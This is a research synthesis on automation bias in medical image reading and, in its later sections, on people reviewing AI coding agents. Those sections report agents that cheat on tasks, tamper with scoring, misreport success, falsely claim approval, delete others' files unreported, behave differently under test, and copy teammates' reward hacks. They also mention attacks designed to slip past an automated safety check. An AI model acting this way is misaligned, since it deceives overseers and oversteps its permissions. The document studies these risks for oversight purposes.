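The less experienced group did better with AI, but neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its performance before. For the experienced group, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate (odds ratio 0.69) therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

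Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish endoscopists may have suffered a temporary effect that occurs only while people alternate between working with and without AI. This is less convincing given a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which followed a centre with AI in half its examination rooms for three years and found no decline in detection in the rooms without it. The study included 53 endoscopists and was not randomised (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Three years of extra practice could also have hidden a modest loss.

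A much larger study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, cannot settle the matter. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI increased detection among both strong and weak endoscopists. But according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers did not know which procedures had used the software, so they could not measure performance without it. A quarter of the endoscopists they surveyed worried about relying on the software too much.

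Deskilling would also distort the excess error rate by lowering the unaided performance that researchers use as the baseline. Suppose years of using the software lowered the unaided sensitivity of the readers in the eye-tracking experiment from 71% to 50%, but left their sensitivity with the software at 39%. The excess error rate would fall from 32 points to 11, and the readers would appear more resistant to the software's errors even though they missed just as many cancers when using it. Researchers who study long-term users therefore need a baseline from before those users started using the tool, or from similar readers who never used it.

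### Trainees who learn with AI

People who train with AI from the start could fail to develop unaided skill, rather than lose it. The little evidence so far does not show this. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with AI and those who had trained conventionally. They reported better quality measures for the AI-trained group, but the study included only six endoscopists, so ordinary differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

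The less experienced endoscopists in Norway provide a second test, although they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI. Their detection rate was 4.4 percentage points higher after AI than before, mostly because some of the weaker performers did few examinations in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03, which is practically no change. AI improved their results while it was on, but little of the improvement lasted.

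Neither study tested how trainees respond when the software is wrong, and radiology trainees may develop differently. Pesapane advises residents to form their own reading before opening the AI output, partly to avoid anchoring. In an editorial on the eye-tracking experiment, which AuntMinnie quotes, Clauser calls for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

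### What an employer can observe in advance

An employer can check specialist training and years of practice before hiring someone. A CV may also list the tools a person has used, and a department can use its software records to count how many cases its current staff have read with a particular tool. But these records measure only exposure, since someone who has read 1,000 cases with a tool may have learned its weaknesses or may have stopped looking for them.

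A CV does not show how well a reader currently performs without AI, but an employer can test this. A test result from before the reader started using AI may no longer be accurate a few years later. To measure resistance to machine errors, an employer would have to show candidates wrong outputs and compare their decisions with unaided ones. This would require many more wrong-advice cases per person than the two used in the chest X-ray experiment.

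## What makes readers less likely to accept errors

An employer can't easily identify readers who resist machine errors, so researchers have also tried changing what readers see, when they see it and what instructions they get. (A second reader may catch an error that the first has accepted, but does not stop the first from accepting it.) Several of these changes seem to reduce false alarms. There is much weaker evidence that any of them helps professionals find what the software missed, and some of it comes from experiments with only five or six readers.

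### Reading before seeing the output

The simplest remedy is to decide before looking at the machine's output. Pesapane recommends this to residents, but an experiment he led gives it little support. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with suggested categories similar to BI-RADS. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. The radiologists saw the altered suggestion before deciding in half of these readings, and after making a first decision in the other half.

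The radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own decision, and gave up a correct decision because of it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it afterward. The difference of two percentage points has a margin of error of at least ten points, so reading first could still have a moderate benefit or do some harm.

The two rates also measure different things. The 36.1% is an agreement rate, but the 33.9% counts only readings in which the radiologist was right before seeing the suggestion. If the radiologists' first decisions were right as often as their unaided readings of the other mammograms (86.2%), they switched in about 39% of the cases they had first got right. Reading first may therefore not have protected them. The order made little difference at any level of experience. The two least experienced radiologists had rates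 of 41.7% and 38.3%, and the two most experienced had rates of 30.0% and 28.3%.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites earlier experiments by Kunar in which people searching for cancer missed fewer cases when the computer's marks appeared only after they had examined the image. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a similar conclusion from a small study in 2020.

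These results may be compatible. Readers who search the whole image before seeing any prompts cannot cut that search short because prompts are absent. But they can still reinterpret a finding afterwards, and in Pesapane's experiment the radiologists only had to move their rating by one category to match the machine. A stricter rule would forbid readers from withdrawing a recall after they see the output, as the GEMINI design in effect did. Even this would not help a reader who provisionally dismisses a doubtful finding because the software is about to check it.

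The main drawback of reading the images before seeing the CAD marks is that it takes longer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists read faster when the marks were available from the start, but found fewer cancers than they did without CAD.

### Explanatory heatmaps

Pesapane and colleagues also tested whether readers recognise wrong suggestions more easily when they see what influenced the software. In another round, the same radiologists read the same mammograms with heatmaps laid over them. They followed 17.8% of the wrong suggestions shown before they made their own decision, and gave up a correct decision in 17.2% of the readings where the suggestion came afterwards. Both rates were about half those without heatmaps.

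The least experienced radiologists improved most. Their rate of biased decisions when suggestions came first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six readings. On the mammograms with unaltered suggestions, accuracy was 90.1% with heatmaps and 86.2% unaided, so the radiologists do not seem to have avoided errors just by ignoring the software.

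However, the heatmap round always came last. By then, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had a whole round in which to notice that many suggestions were wrong. Any distrust they had developed would look like a benefit of the heatmaps, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two when everyone follows the same order. The effects are also smaller after adjustment. For suggestions that came first, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, not the raw 18%.

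A second problem is that the researchers made up the errors, but the heatmaps came from the software. If they changed only the suggested category, the heatmap still reflected the software's original assessment and could contradict the suggestion next to it. Genuine errors are probably harder to spot. If software mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, its heatmap will probably highlight that tissue, and if it misses a cancer, the heatmap may show nothing there.

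Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found much less benefit when they randomly assigned radiologists to different explanations. One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a list of attributes, such as the density and margin of a mass. Radiologists in all three groups tended to follow wrong suggestions. The two experiments divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, or about 13 per group, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as in Pesapane's experiment. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so this study did not test real heatmaps either.

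Explanations can also make advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested arrows pointing to the part of a chest X-ray that the suggested diagnosis was based on. The arrows helped doctors who were not radiologists when the advice was correct. But in the later chest X-ray experiment with 220 doctors, such cues seemed to encourage too much reliance.

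Pesapane's rates combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low. Heatmaps seem more likely to help readers reject false alarms than catch cancers the software missed, because a blank heatmap over a cancer could be as falsely reassuring as a missing prompt.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If software can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, it can withhold its output in those cases and leave the decision to the reader. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have mostly tested it in simulations, which assume that people then decide as they would have without software.

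In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found that this assumption does not fully hold. They recruited 259 hospital clinicians, mostly doctors, with a median of five years in practice. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these.

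Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. For about half of the clinicians, the AI showed a score for every condition. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores that were likely to mislead them. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
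| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The overall gain is also less certain than it looks, because Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group against the decisions made without AI and did not test whether 55% was significantly better than 50%.

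The missed treatments in the last column are not strictly cases of accepting a machine error, because the clinicians had no wrong output to agree with. They may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing. Before continuing, they had to confirm that it did not mean this, but people can pass such a check and still feel reassured. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily, so clinicians gave less thought to the others.

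Experience with other tools may also contribute. Readers can reasonably take some reassurance when ordinary CAD software shows no prompt. They could easily react the same way when a system withholds a prediction, even though its uncertainty is a reason to look more carefully.

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than doctors, benefited more from the deferrals. Their accuracy fell from 66% without AI to 48% with wrong predictions, and was 61% when the AI withheld those predictions. For doctors, the figures were 62%, 52% and 54%. But in both groups, the share of patients who needed treatment and went untreated was still about ten percentage points higher when the AI withheld its predictions than without AI.

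Prior use of decision-support tools seemed to matter more for these misses. They rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. This could mean people learn how to interpret a deferral. However, the experienced users were also older and more often doctors, and the researchers did not test these subgroup differences for statistical significance.

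The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Real software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would show some of its errors and withhold more of its correct predictions.

### Warning readers about the tool

Kunar and Watson tested warnings in three experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 40 people who had no medical training. The participants learned to recognise a few masses and then looked for them in mammograms. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the masses. For another 20%, the box was in the wrong place, and the remaining 20% had no box. A quarter of the mammograms without a mass also had a box.

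In each experiment, half of the participants read about the benefits of the boxes and half read a warning. The mild warning told participants that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The strong warning told them that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. The table compares participants who read the warning with those who read about the benefits.

| Warning | Mammograms with a mass | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | Misses when there was no box | False alarms when a healthy image had a box |
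|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Strong | 50% | Fewer | No clear difference | Fewer |
| Strong | 10% | No clear difference | No clear difference | Fewer |

The strong warning reduced false alarms in both experiments. It reduced misses only when masses were common and the box was in the wrong place, and that reduction was barely significant (p = 0.04). The warning never clearly helped people find unmarked cancers. Skitka's warning to students in the flight simulator likewise reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

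Misses are especially hard to reduce when disease is rare, because people stop searching sooner and become less willing to report a finding. Even the 10% prevalence in the third experiment is more than ten times the rate in English screening, so these results give little reason to expect that a warning would help screening readers find more of the cancers the software misses.

The warnings had no obvious drawback, since people who read them found about as many of the correctly marked masses as those who did not. But the comparison group for the strong warning was told to use the boxes, which may explain some of the difference. It would also be strange for a hospital to pay for software and then tell professionals to ignore it. Kunar and Watson suggest training readers to recognise the situations in which the software tends to fail. This is more practical, but their experiments did not test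 it.

Tests on professionals have been less encouraging. In their second experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, while a fourth group saw no video. None of the videos did much to reduce the influence of wrong suggestions. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulation with lung scans, the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference to radiologists' assessments. However, the radiologists changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output, so the AI had little influence for the tutorials to reduce.

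Kunar and Watson think trainees might benefit most from warnings, citing evidence that experienced readers rely less on prompts. This is plausible for false alarms, but all their participants were beginners, so the experiments could not compare them with experienced readers.

### Records and accountability

Whether a hospital keeps the machine's output may also affect how readers respond to it. If the output stays in the patient's file, anyone who investigates a missed cancer can see that the software flagged it and the radiologist disagreed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping the output makes radiologists more likely to agree with it when it is wrong.

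The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. In three sessions they saw supposed AI results, which the researchers had prepared and made wrong for 12 of the X-rays. In one of these sessions, they heard that the hospital would delete the AI results, and in the other two that it would keep them. In the last session, a box also surrounded the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". The percentages below are for the 12 cases with a wrong result.

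| Session | Cancers missed when AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made more errors when they thought the hospital would keep the AI's results than when they thought it would delete them. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). It was also small compared with the effect of the AI, which raised the error rates by 24 and 29 percentage points even when the radiologists thought its results would be deleted.

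The analysis covers only five radiologists, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers each, so a difference of 5.5 points in false alarms is about two readings out of 40. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who had become suspicious about the purpose of the study and had not noticed whether the results would be kept or deleted. They did not compare junior and senior readers.

Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes than in the one where the AI results were kept without boxes (p = 0.04), a difference of two or three readings out of 20. This is odd because the boxes appeared only on "abnormal" results, so none of the missed cancers had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays and left them more attention for the "normal" ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may have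 remembered some of the X-rays or become more sceptical of AI.

Accountability could make readers either less or more likely to accept errors. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, says automation bias decreases when people feel accountable for their own decisions. But a record of the AI's result mainly makes readers answerable for disagreeing with it. The radiologists who felt compelled to follow up doubtful aneurysms for legal reasons were responding to this kind of accountability, which encourages commission errors. Deleting the results would ease the pressure, but the hospital would lose the evidence it needs to find where its software fails.

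Bernstein and colleagues also told the radiologists in every session that senior colleagues would evaluate their performance, so the experiment cannot show whether this helped. The radiologists still accepted many wrong results. A hospital could instead record the reader's decision before the AI output appears, as Pesapane and colleagues recommend. Readers would then have to answer for abandoning a correct decision as well as for overruling the software. This seems sensible, but neither experiment tested it.

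### Setting the threshold

A hospital or vendor can also change which errors the software makes. Lowering the threshold for a prompt reduces the number of missed cancers but adds false alarms. Taib and colleagues favour this for software that supports readers, because the readers in their experiment coped better with false alarms than with misses. However, mammograms with more prompts take longer to read. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time in the experiment rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

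Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) tested two thresholds in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. Three residents and three board-certified radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients, first unaided and then with the software at one threshold. At least a month later, they repeated this at the other threshold. The table shows results for nodules, masses and similar abnormalities, which 139 of the patients had. The readers' figures are averages.

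| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities missed by the software | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms from the software | 144 | 107 |
| Abnormalities missed by readers, without and with software | 15.7 → 11.2 | 16.8 → 12.3 |
| False alarms from readers, without and with software | 106.7 → 112.7 | 96.5 → 100.7 |

With the software, readers' specificity was 57.3% at the high threshold and 52.3% at the low one, a statistically significant difference. Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the threshold influenced the readers. But most of the difference existed before the readers saw any output, since their unaided specificity in the same sessions was 59.1% and 54.8%. Compared with these baselines, the low threshold led to only about two more false alarms per reader than the high one, although the software itself produced 37 more. The software also reduced missed abnormalities by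 4.5 at both thresholds.

This suggests that professional readers can dismiss most of the extra false alarms. It doesn't show that they gain from the lower threshold, perhaps because the software missed so few abnormalities at either setting. The averages also cannot show what happened on the few it missed.

A lower threshold makes the software miss fewer findings, but readers might be more likely to accept each remaining miss, which would partly offset the benefit. This is because the absence of a mark is more reassuring when the software misses less. In this study, the absence of a mark should have reduced the odds of an abnormality to 13% of their previous value at the high threshold and to 7% at the low one.

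Even so, the lower threshold would probably reduce the total harm. Suppose that, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, unaided readers find 71% of the abnormalities that the software misses, but only 39% when they use it at the high threshold. The software misses 7.2% of abnormalities at that threshold, so readers would lose 2.3 points of overall sensitivity (7.2% × (71 − 39)). At the low threshold it misses 2.9%. Even if readers accepted every one of these misses, they would lose about 2 points (2.9% × 71), slightly less than at the high threshold.

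If the threshold is too low, false alarms can overwhelm the readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with a person as the first reader in double reading. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. But at the chosen threshold, the AI's lower specificity outweighed this advantage, and final accuracy was 80.8% with AI reading first and 85.0% with a person reading first.

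The best threshold may also depend on who is reading. Residents and neuroradiologists responded quite differently to false alarms in the aneurysm experiment, so a department staffed mainly by specialists could probably use a lower threshold, but one that relied on residents might have to accept many more unnecessary tests with the same threshold. A threshold that works well in a trial with experienced readers may be a poor choice for beginners.

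## Whether the findings carry over to people who review AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing software, with little guidance along the way. A person often has to approve their actions or check the finished work, much as a radiologist checks CAD output. The radiology experiments suggest that reviewers will accept many of an agent's errors, and a large experiment with a coding agent supports this. The radiology experiments are less useful for predicting which reviewers will accept fewer errors, and no study seems to compare how many faults senior and junior developers catch in an agent's work.

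### How closely the two jobs match

The comparison with screening is based on the assumptions that agents rarely make errors, that a person must approve the result, and that this person is under pressure to work quickly. Each assumption holds for only some uses of agents.

Some agent errors are fairly rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them, or one session in 50. A reviewer who checked every session would still see such a case far more often than a screening reader sees a cancer that the software has missed (roughly one mammogram in 1,100).

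Reliability varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The estimates are imprecise (4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), and they leave out unintentional mistakes such as bugs.

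Honest mistakes are common when the tasks are long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

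A model fails half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon. Someone who reviews work of that length has good reason to expect errors, much like a reader with an enriched test set. Someone who approves single commands is closer to a screening reader, because almost every command is harmless.

People are less often required to approve what an AI agent does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In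 other cases a person may see only the finished work, or none of it, and we can learn little from studies of aided readers about work that nobody reviews.

The easiest assumption to accept is that people who review AI agents are under pressure to work quickly. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often while busy with something else. In an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. The number of decisions may matter more than the time available for each, since a ten-second limit did not increase the number of correct judgements that pathologists overturned.

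### Where the comparison breaks down

A radiologist sees the whole image, but a person who reviews an agent often sees a summary that the agent wrote, and may not have time to read everything it did. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they compile software. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. No reviewer, however skilled, could have found this error by relying on the agent's own account.

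Because of this, the finding that senior readers resist false alarms carries over less well. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study could examine the spot the software had marked. An action the agent leaves out of its summary is more like an unmarked cancer, which even very experienced readers often missed when they used software. The advice to read before seeing the output is also harder to apply, because the reviewer would need the full record of the agent's work and enough time to form a view of it before opening the summary.

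People who review AI agents also get less regular feedback on errors than people who read screening scans. Screening programmes learn about many missed cancers within two or three years, because the cancers cause symptoms or show up at the next round. With agents, an automated test can expose a coding fault within minutes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and nobody may ever recognise a poor choice of research direction. This weakens the argument that reviewers can reasonably follow a good machine, because that argument depends on knowing how often the machine is wrong on similar work.

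Reviewers could easily draw the wrong conclusions from the errors they hear about. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the METR tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Watching an agent pass hundreds of automated tests teaches a developer a lot about its coding but very little about its judgement.

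The agent may also be better at the task than the reviewer. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The software in the lung pathology study was far more accurate than the unaided pathologists, but they could diagnose every case themselves, so researchers could measure what the software changed. If a task takes an expert 27 hours, or the reviewer could not do it at all, researchers have no practical way to get an unaided decision for comparison. This makes it hard to measure both the excess error rate and the unaided skill that the studies of the best readers depend on.

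A reviewer who is less able than the agent can still be useful, since checking a result is often easier than producing it. This is truer of a calculation with a known answer than of a research plan.

The most troubling difference is that an agent may hide its errors. CAD misses a cancer because its algorithm does not recognise it, whereas an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and then report that it did the task properly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and deception. The list does not measure how common such incidents are, but the analysis of 8,600 sessions also found agents that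 falsely claimed a review agent had approved their work.

Heatmaps seemed to help radiologists reject wrong suggestions, but perhaps only because the heatmaps contradicted those suggestions. An AI agent that writes its own explanation can conceal an error by making the explanation consistent with it, which weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard.

A good test record is also less reassuring for an AI agent than for CAD software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. CAD software processes an image the same way in a reader study and in a clinic, so the miss rate measured in the study at least describes the program that the clinic uses. An agent might behave better when it recognises a test, and a reviewer who relied on the test results would then trust it too much.

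### Approval habits of people who use coding agents

People give a coding agent more freedom as they get used to it. The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study says that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when they see a problem.

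That may be right, but the figures do not show whether users interrupt when the agent is wrong. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can object at the next prompt. Interruptions could therefore have risen just because the prompts were gone, with no change in how many errors people catch.

Experience in this study means time with the tool, not years as a developer. According to Anthropic's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, the data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used their accounts for only about five months. Those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic also points out that the default settings required approval for every action, so some users may have taken a while to change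 them.

The same text reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell over time from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. The agent may have needed less help, or the staff may have checked less. The same ambiguity affects the hospital data, in which radiologists rejected fewer AI results over time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which is more informative because it shows that they do not accept everything it proposes. But a user may reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, because they want something different.

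Anthropic tested the prompts more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The table is calculated from the published counts.

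| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89.0%. Few professionals would have typed such a command themselves, so most of the 910 approvals probably count as accepting a machine error in the sense used for radiologists. The experiment does not distinguish testers who read the command and judged it safe from those who never noticed what it was. Radiology has the same distinction, between reinterpretation and a shortened search. Better training might help people who misjudge a command but would do little for those who approve it without reading.

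The 13.6% may also be lower than it would be in real work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was comparing human review with a product it wanted to make the default. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3%, as ordinary users do, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but if they rejected 13%, they could hardly tell them apart.

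Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the data don't track any individual's vigilance over time. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

These testers would also have added little to the automated check. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, they rejected six, or 5%. If people reviewed only the commands the check allowed, and behaved as these testers did, the share of dangerous commands blocked would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers and the check both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been unrelated. But the main reason the testers would have helped so little is that they missed nearly all the dangerous commands,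 whereas in the UK trial of the ImageChecker the main reason a second opinion helped so little was shared difficulty.

Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, and an AI model graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

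### Whether senior developers catch more faults

Anthropic's experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect of seniority. If half the testers had been senior and half junior, the margin of error on the difference between their detection rates would have been about four percentage points. But Anthropic does not break down the results by experience, and a permission prompt would in any case test vigilance more than knowledge of code.

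The closest experiment on code review, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), measured reviewers' opinions of the code. It varied what they believed about the author while keeping the code the same. Information about AI use did not affect their judgements. Reviewers who thought the author was junior rated the code lower in quality (a difference of 0.18), readability (0.14) and security (0.12), but they did not write more comments on it. The drop in ratings did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers.

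This result shows that reviewers judge code partly by information about its author, and gives no sign that senior reviewers do this less. It cannot show who would have found more faults, because a reviewer can give a low rating without finding anything wrong. The lack of an AI effect also fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which labelling wrong advice as coming from AI did not make radiologists less likely to follow it. Knowing that an agent wrote the code may not make a reviewer check it more carefully.

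*From Junior to Senior* (2026) comes closer to the review of AI agents but uses a different method. In interviews, it asked five senior engineers to assess debugging work that junior engineers had done with AI tools. For each of two juniors, the seniors saw the code, a written reflection and statistics on which AI suggestions the junior had accepted. Because the researchers had first shown the seniors the three bugs in the program, the interviews can show how experienced engineers reason about such work, but not whether they would have spotted the bugs themselves. No junior engineers did the same assessment for comparison.

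Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions also covers expertise, but it is about whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Someone could direct an agent well and still miss a fault in the result.

To find out whether seniority protects reviewers from accepting an agent's errors, researchers would have to give senior and junior developers the same agent-written changes, some with known faults. Another group at each level would review the code without the agent's summary, to show how many faults people miss without it. Software could record which lines each reviewer opened and for how long, much as eye tracking does in radiology. These records would help distinguish reviewers who missed a fault because they never opened the faulty lines from those who studied the lines and still approved the change, perhaps because they accepted the agent's account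 of them.

If the pattern in radiology holds, seniority will help reviewers most when the agent raises a false alarm, such as a bug report about working code, and least when it fails to report a fault. Most worries about agents concern unreported faults, so the evidence that experience helps radiologists reject false alarms gives an employer little reason to rely on senior reviewers.

### Machines as reviewers

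An automated reviewer at least does not get tired. Anthropic's check blocked the same share of clearly dangerous commands however long the session lasted. But when the AI safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

AI reviewers do much worse on faults they cannot recognise from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. In the first, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap year rule, and Anthropic's Claude found all five in every run. The task was easier because the reviewer could compare the code to a written description of what it should do. In the second, finding the bugs required knowledge of the code's field, and detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across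 the bugs. In all five reviews of a function that interpolated rates, the AI flagged the same assumption about sorting, missed that the interpolation method was wrong and declared the code correct.

Running one model five times is therefore a poor substitute for five independent reviewers. The third experiment used four models from three families. Detection again ranged from 0% to 100%, but this time it depended on the model family as well as the bug. Models from different families may miss different bugs, but five bugs are too few to estimate how often one model would catch what another missed.

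Catching a fault may also be less useful when several AI agents work together, because the other agents can copy it, whereas other CAD systems don't learn from a false prompt that a radiologist dismisses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In the first round of another experiment, before there was anything to copy, 33% cheated. If the conditions were comparable, the rejection may have stopped the cheat from spreading without making the agents more honest. In other tests, though, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

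An AI reviewer can also accept another machine's errors. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested this in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* by giving agents based on four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each agent first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave it a finding that reversed the truth, either through an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and it answered again. The table covers only the questions that the agent first got right, so the last two columns show how often it switched to the wrong answer.

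| Model | Right from the image alone | Switched after the tool's false finding | Switched after the radiologist's false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 17 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
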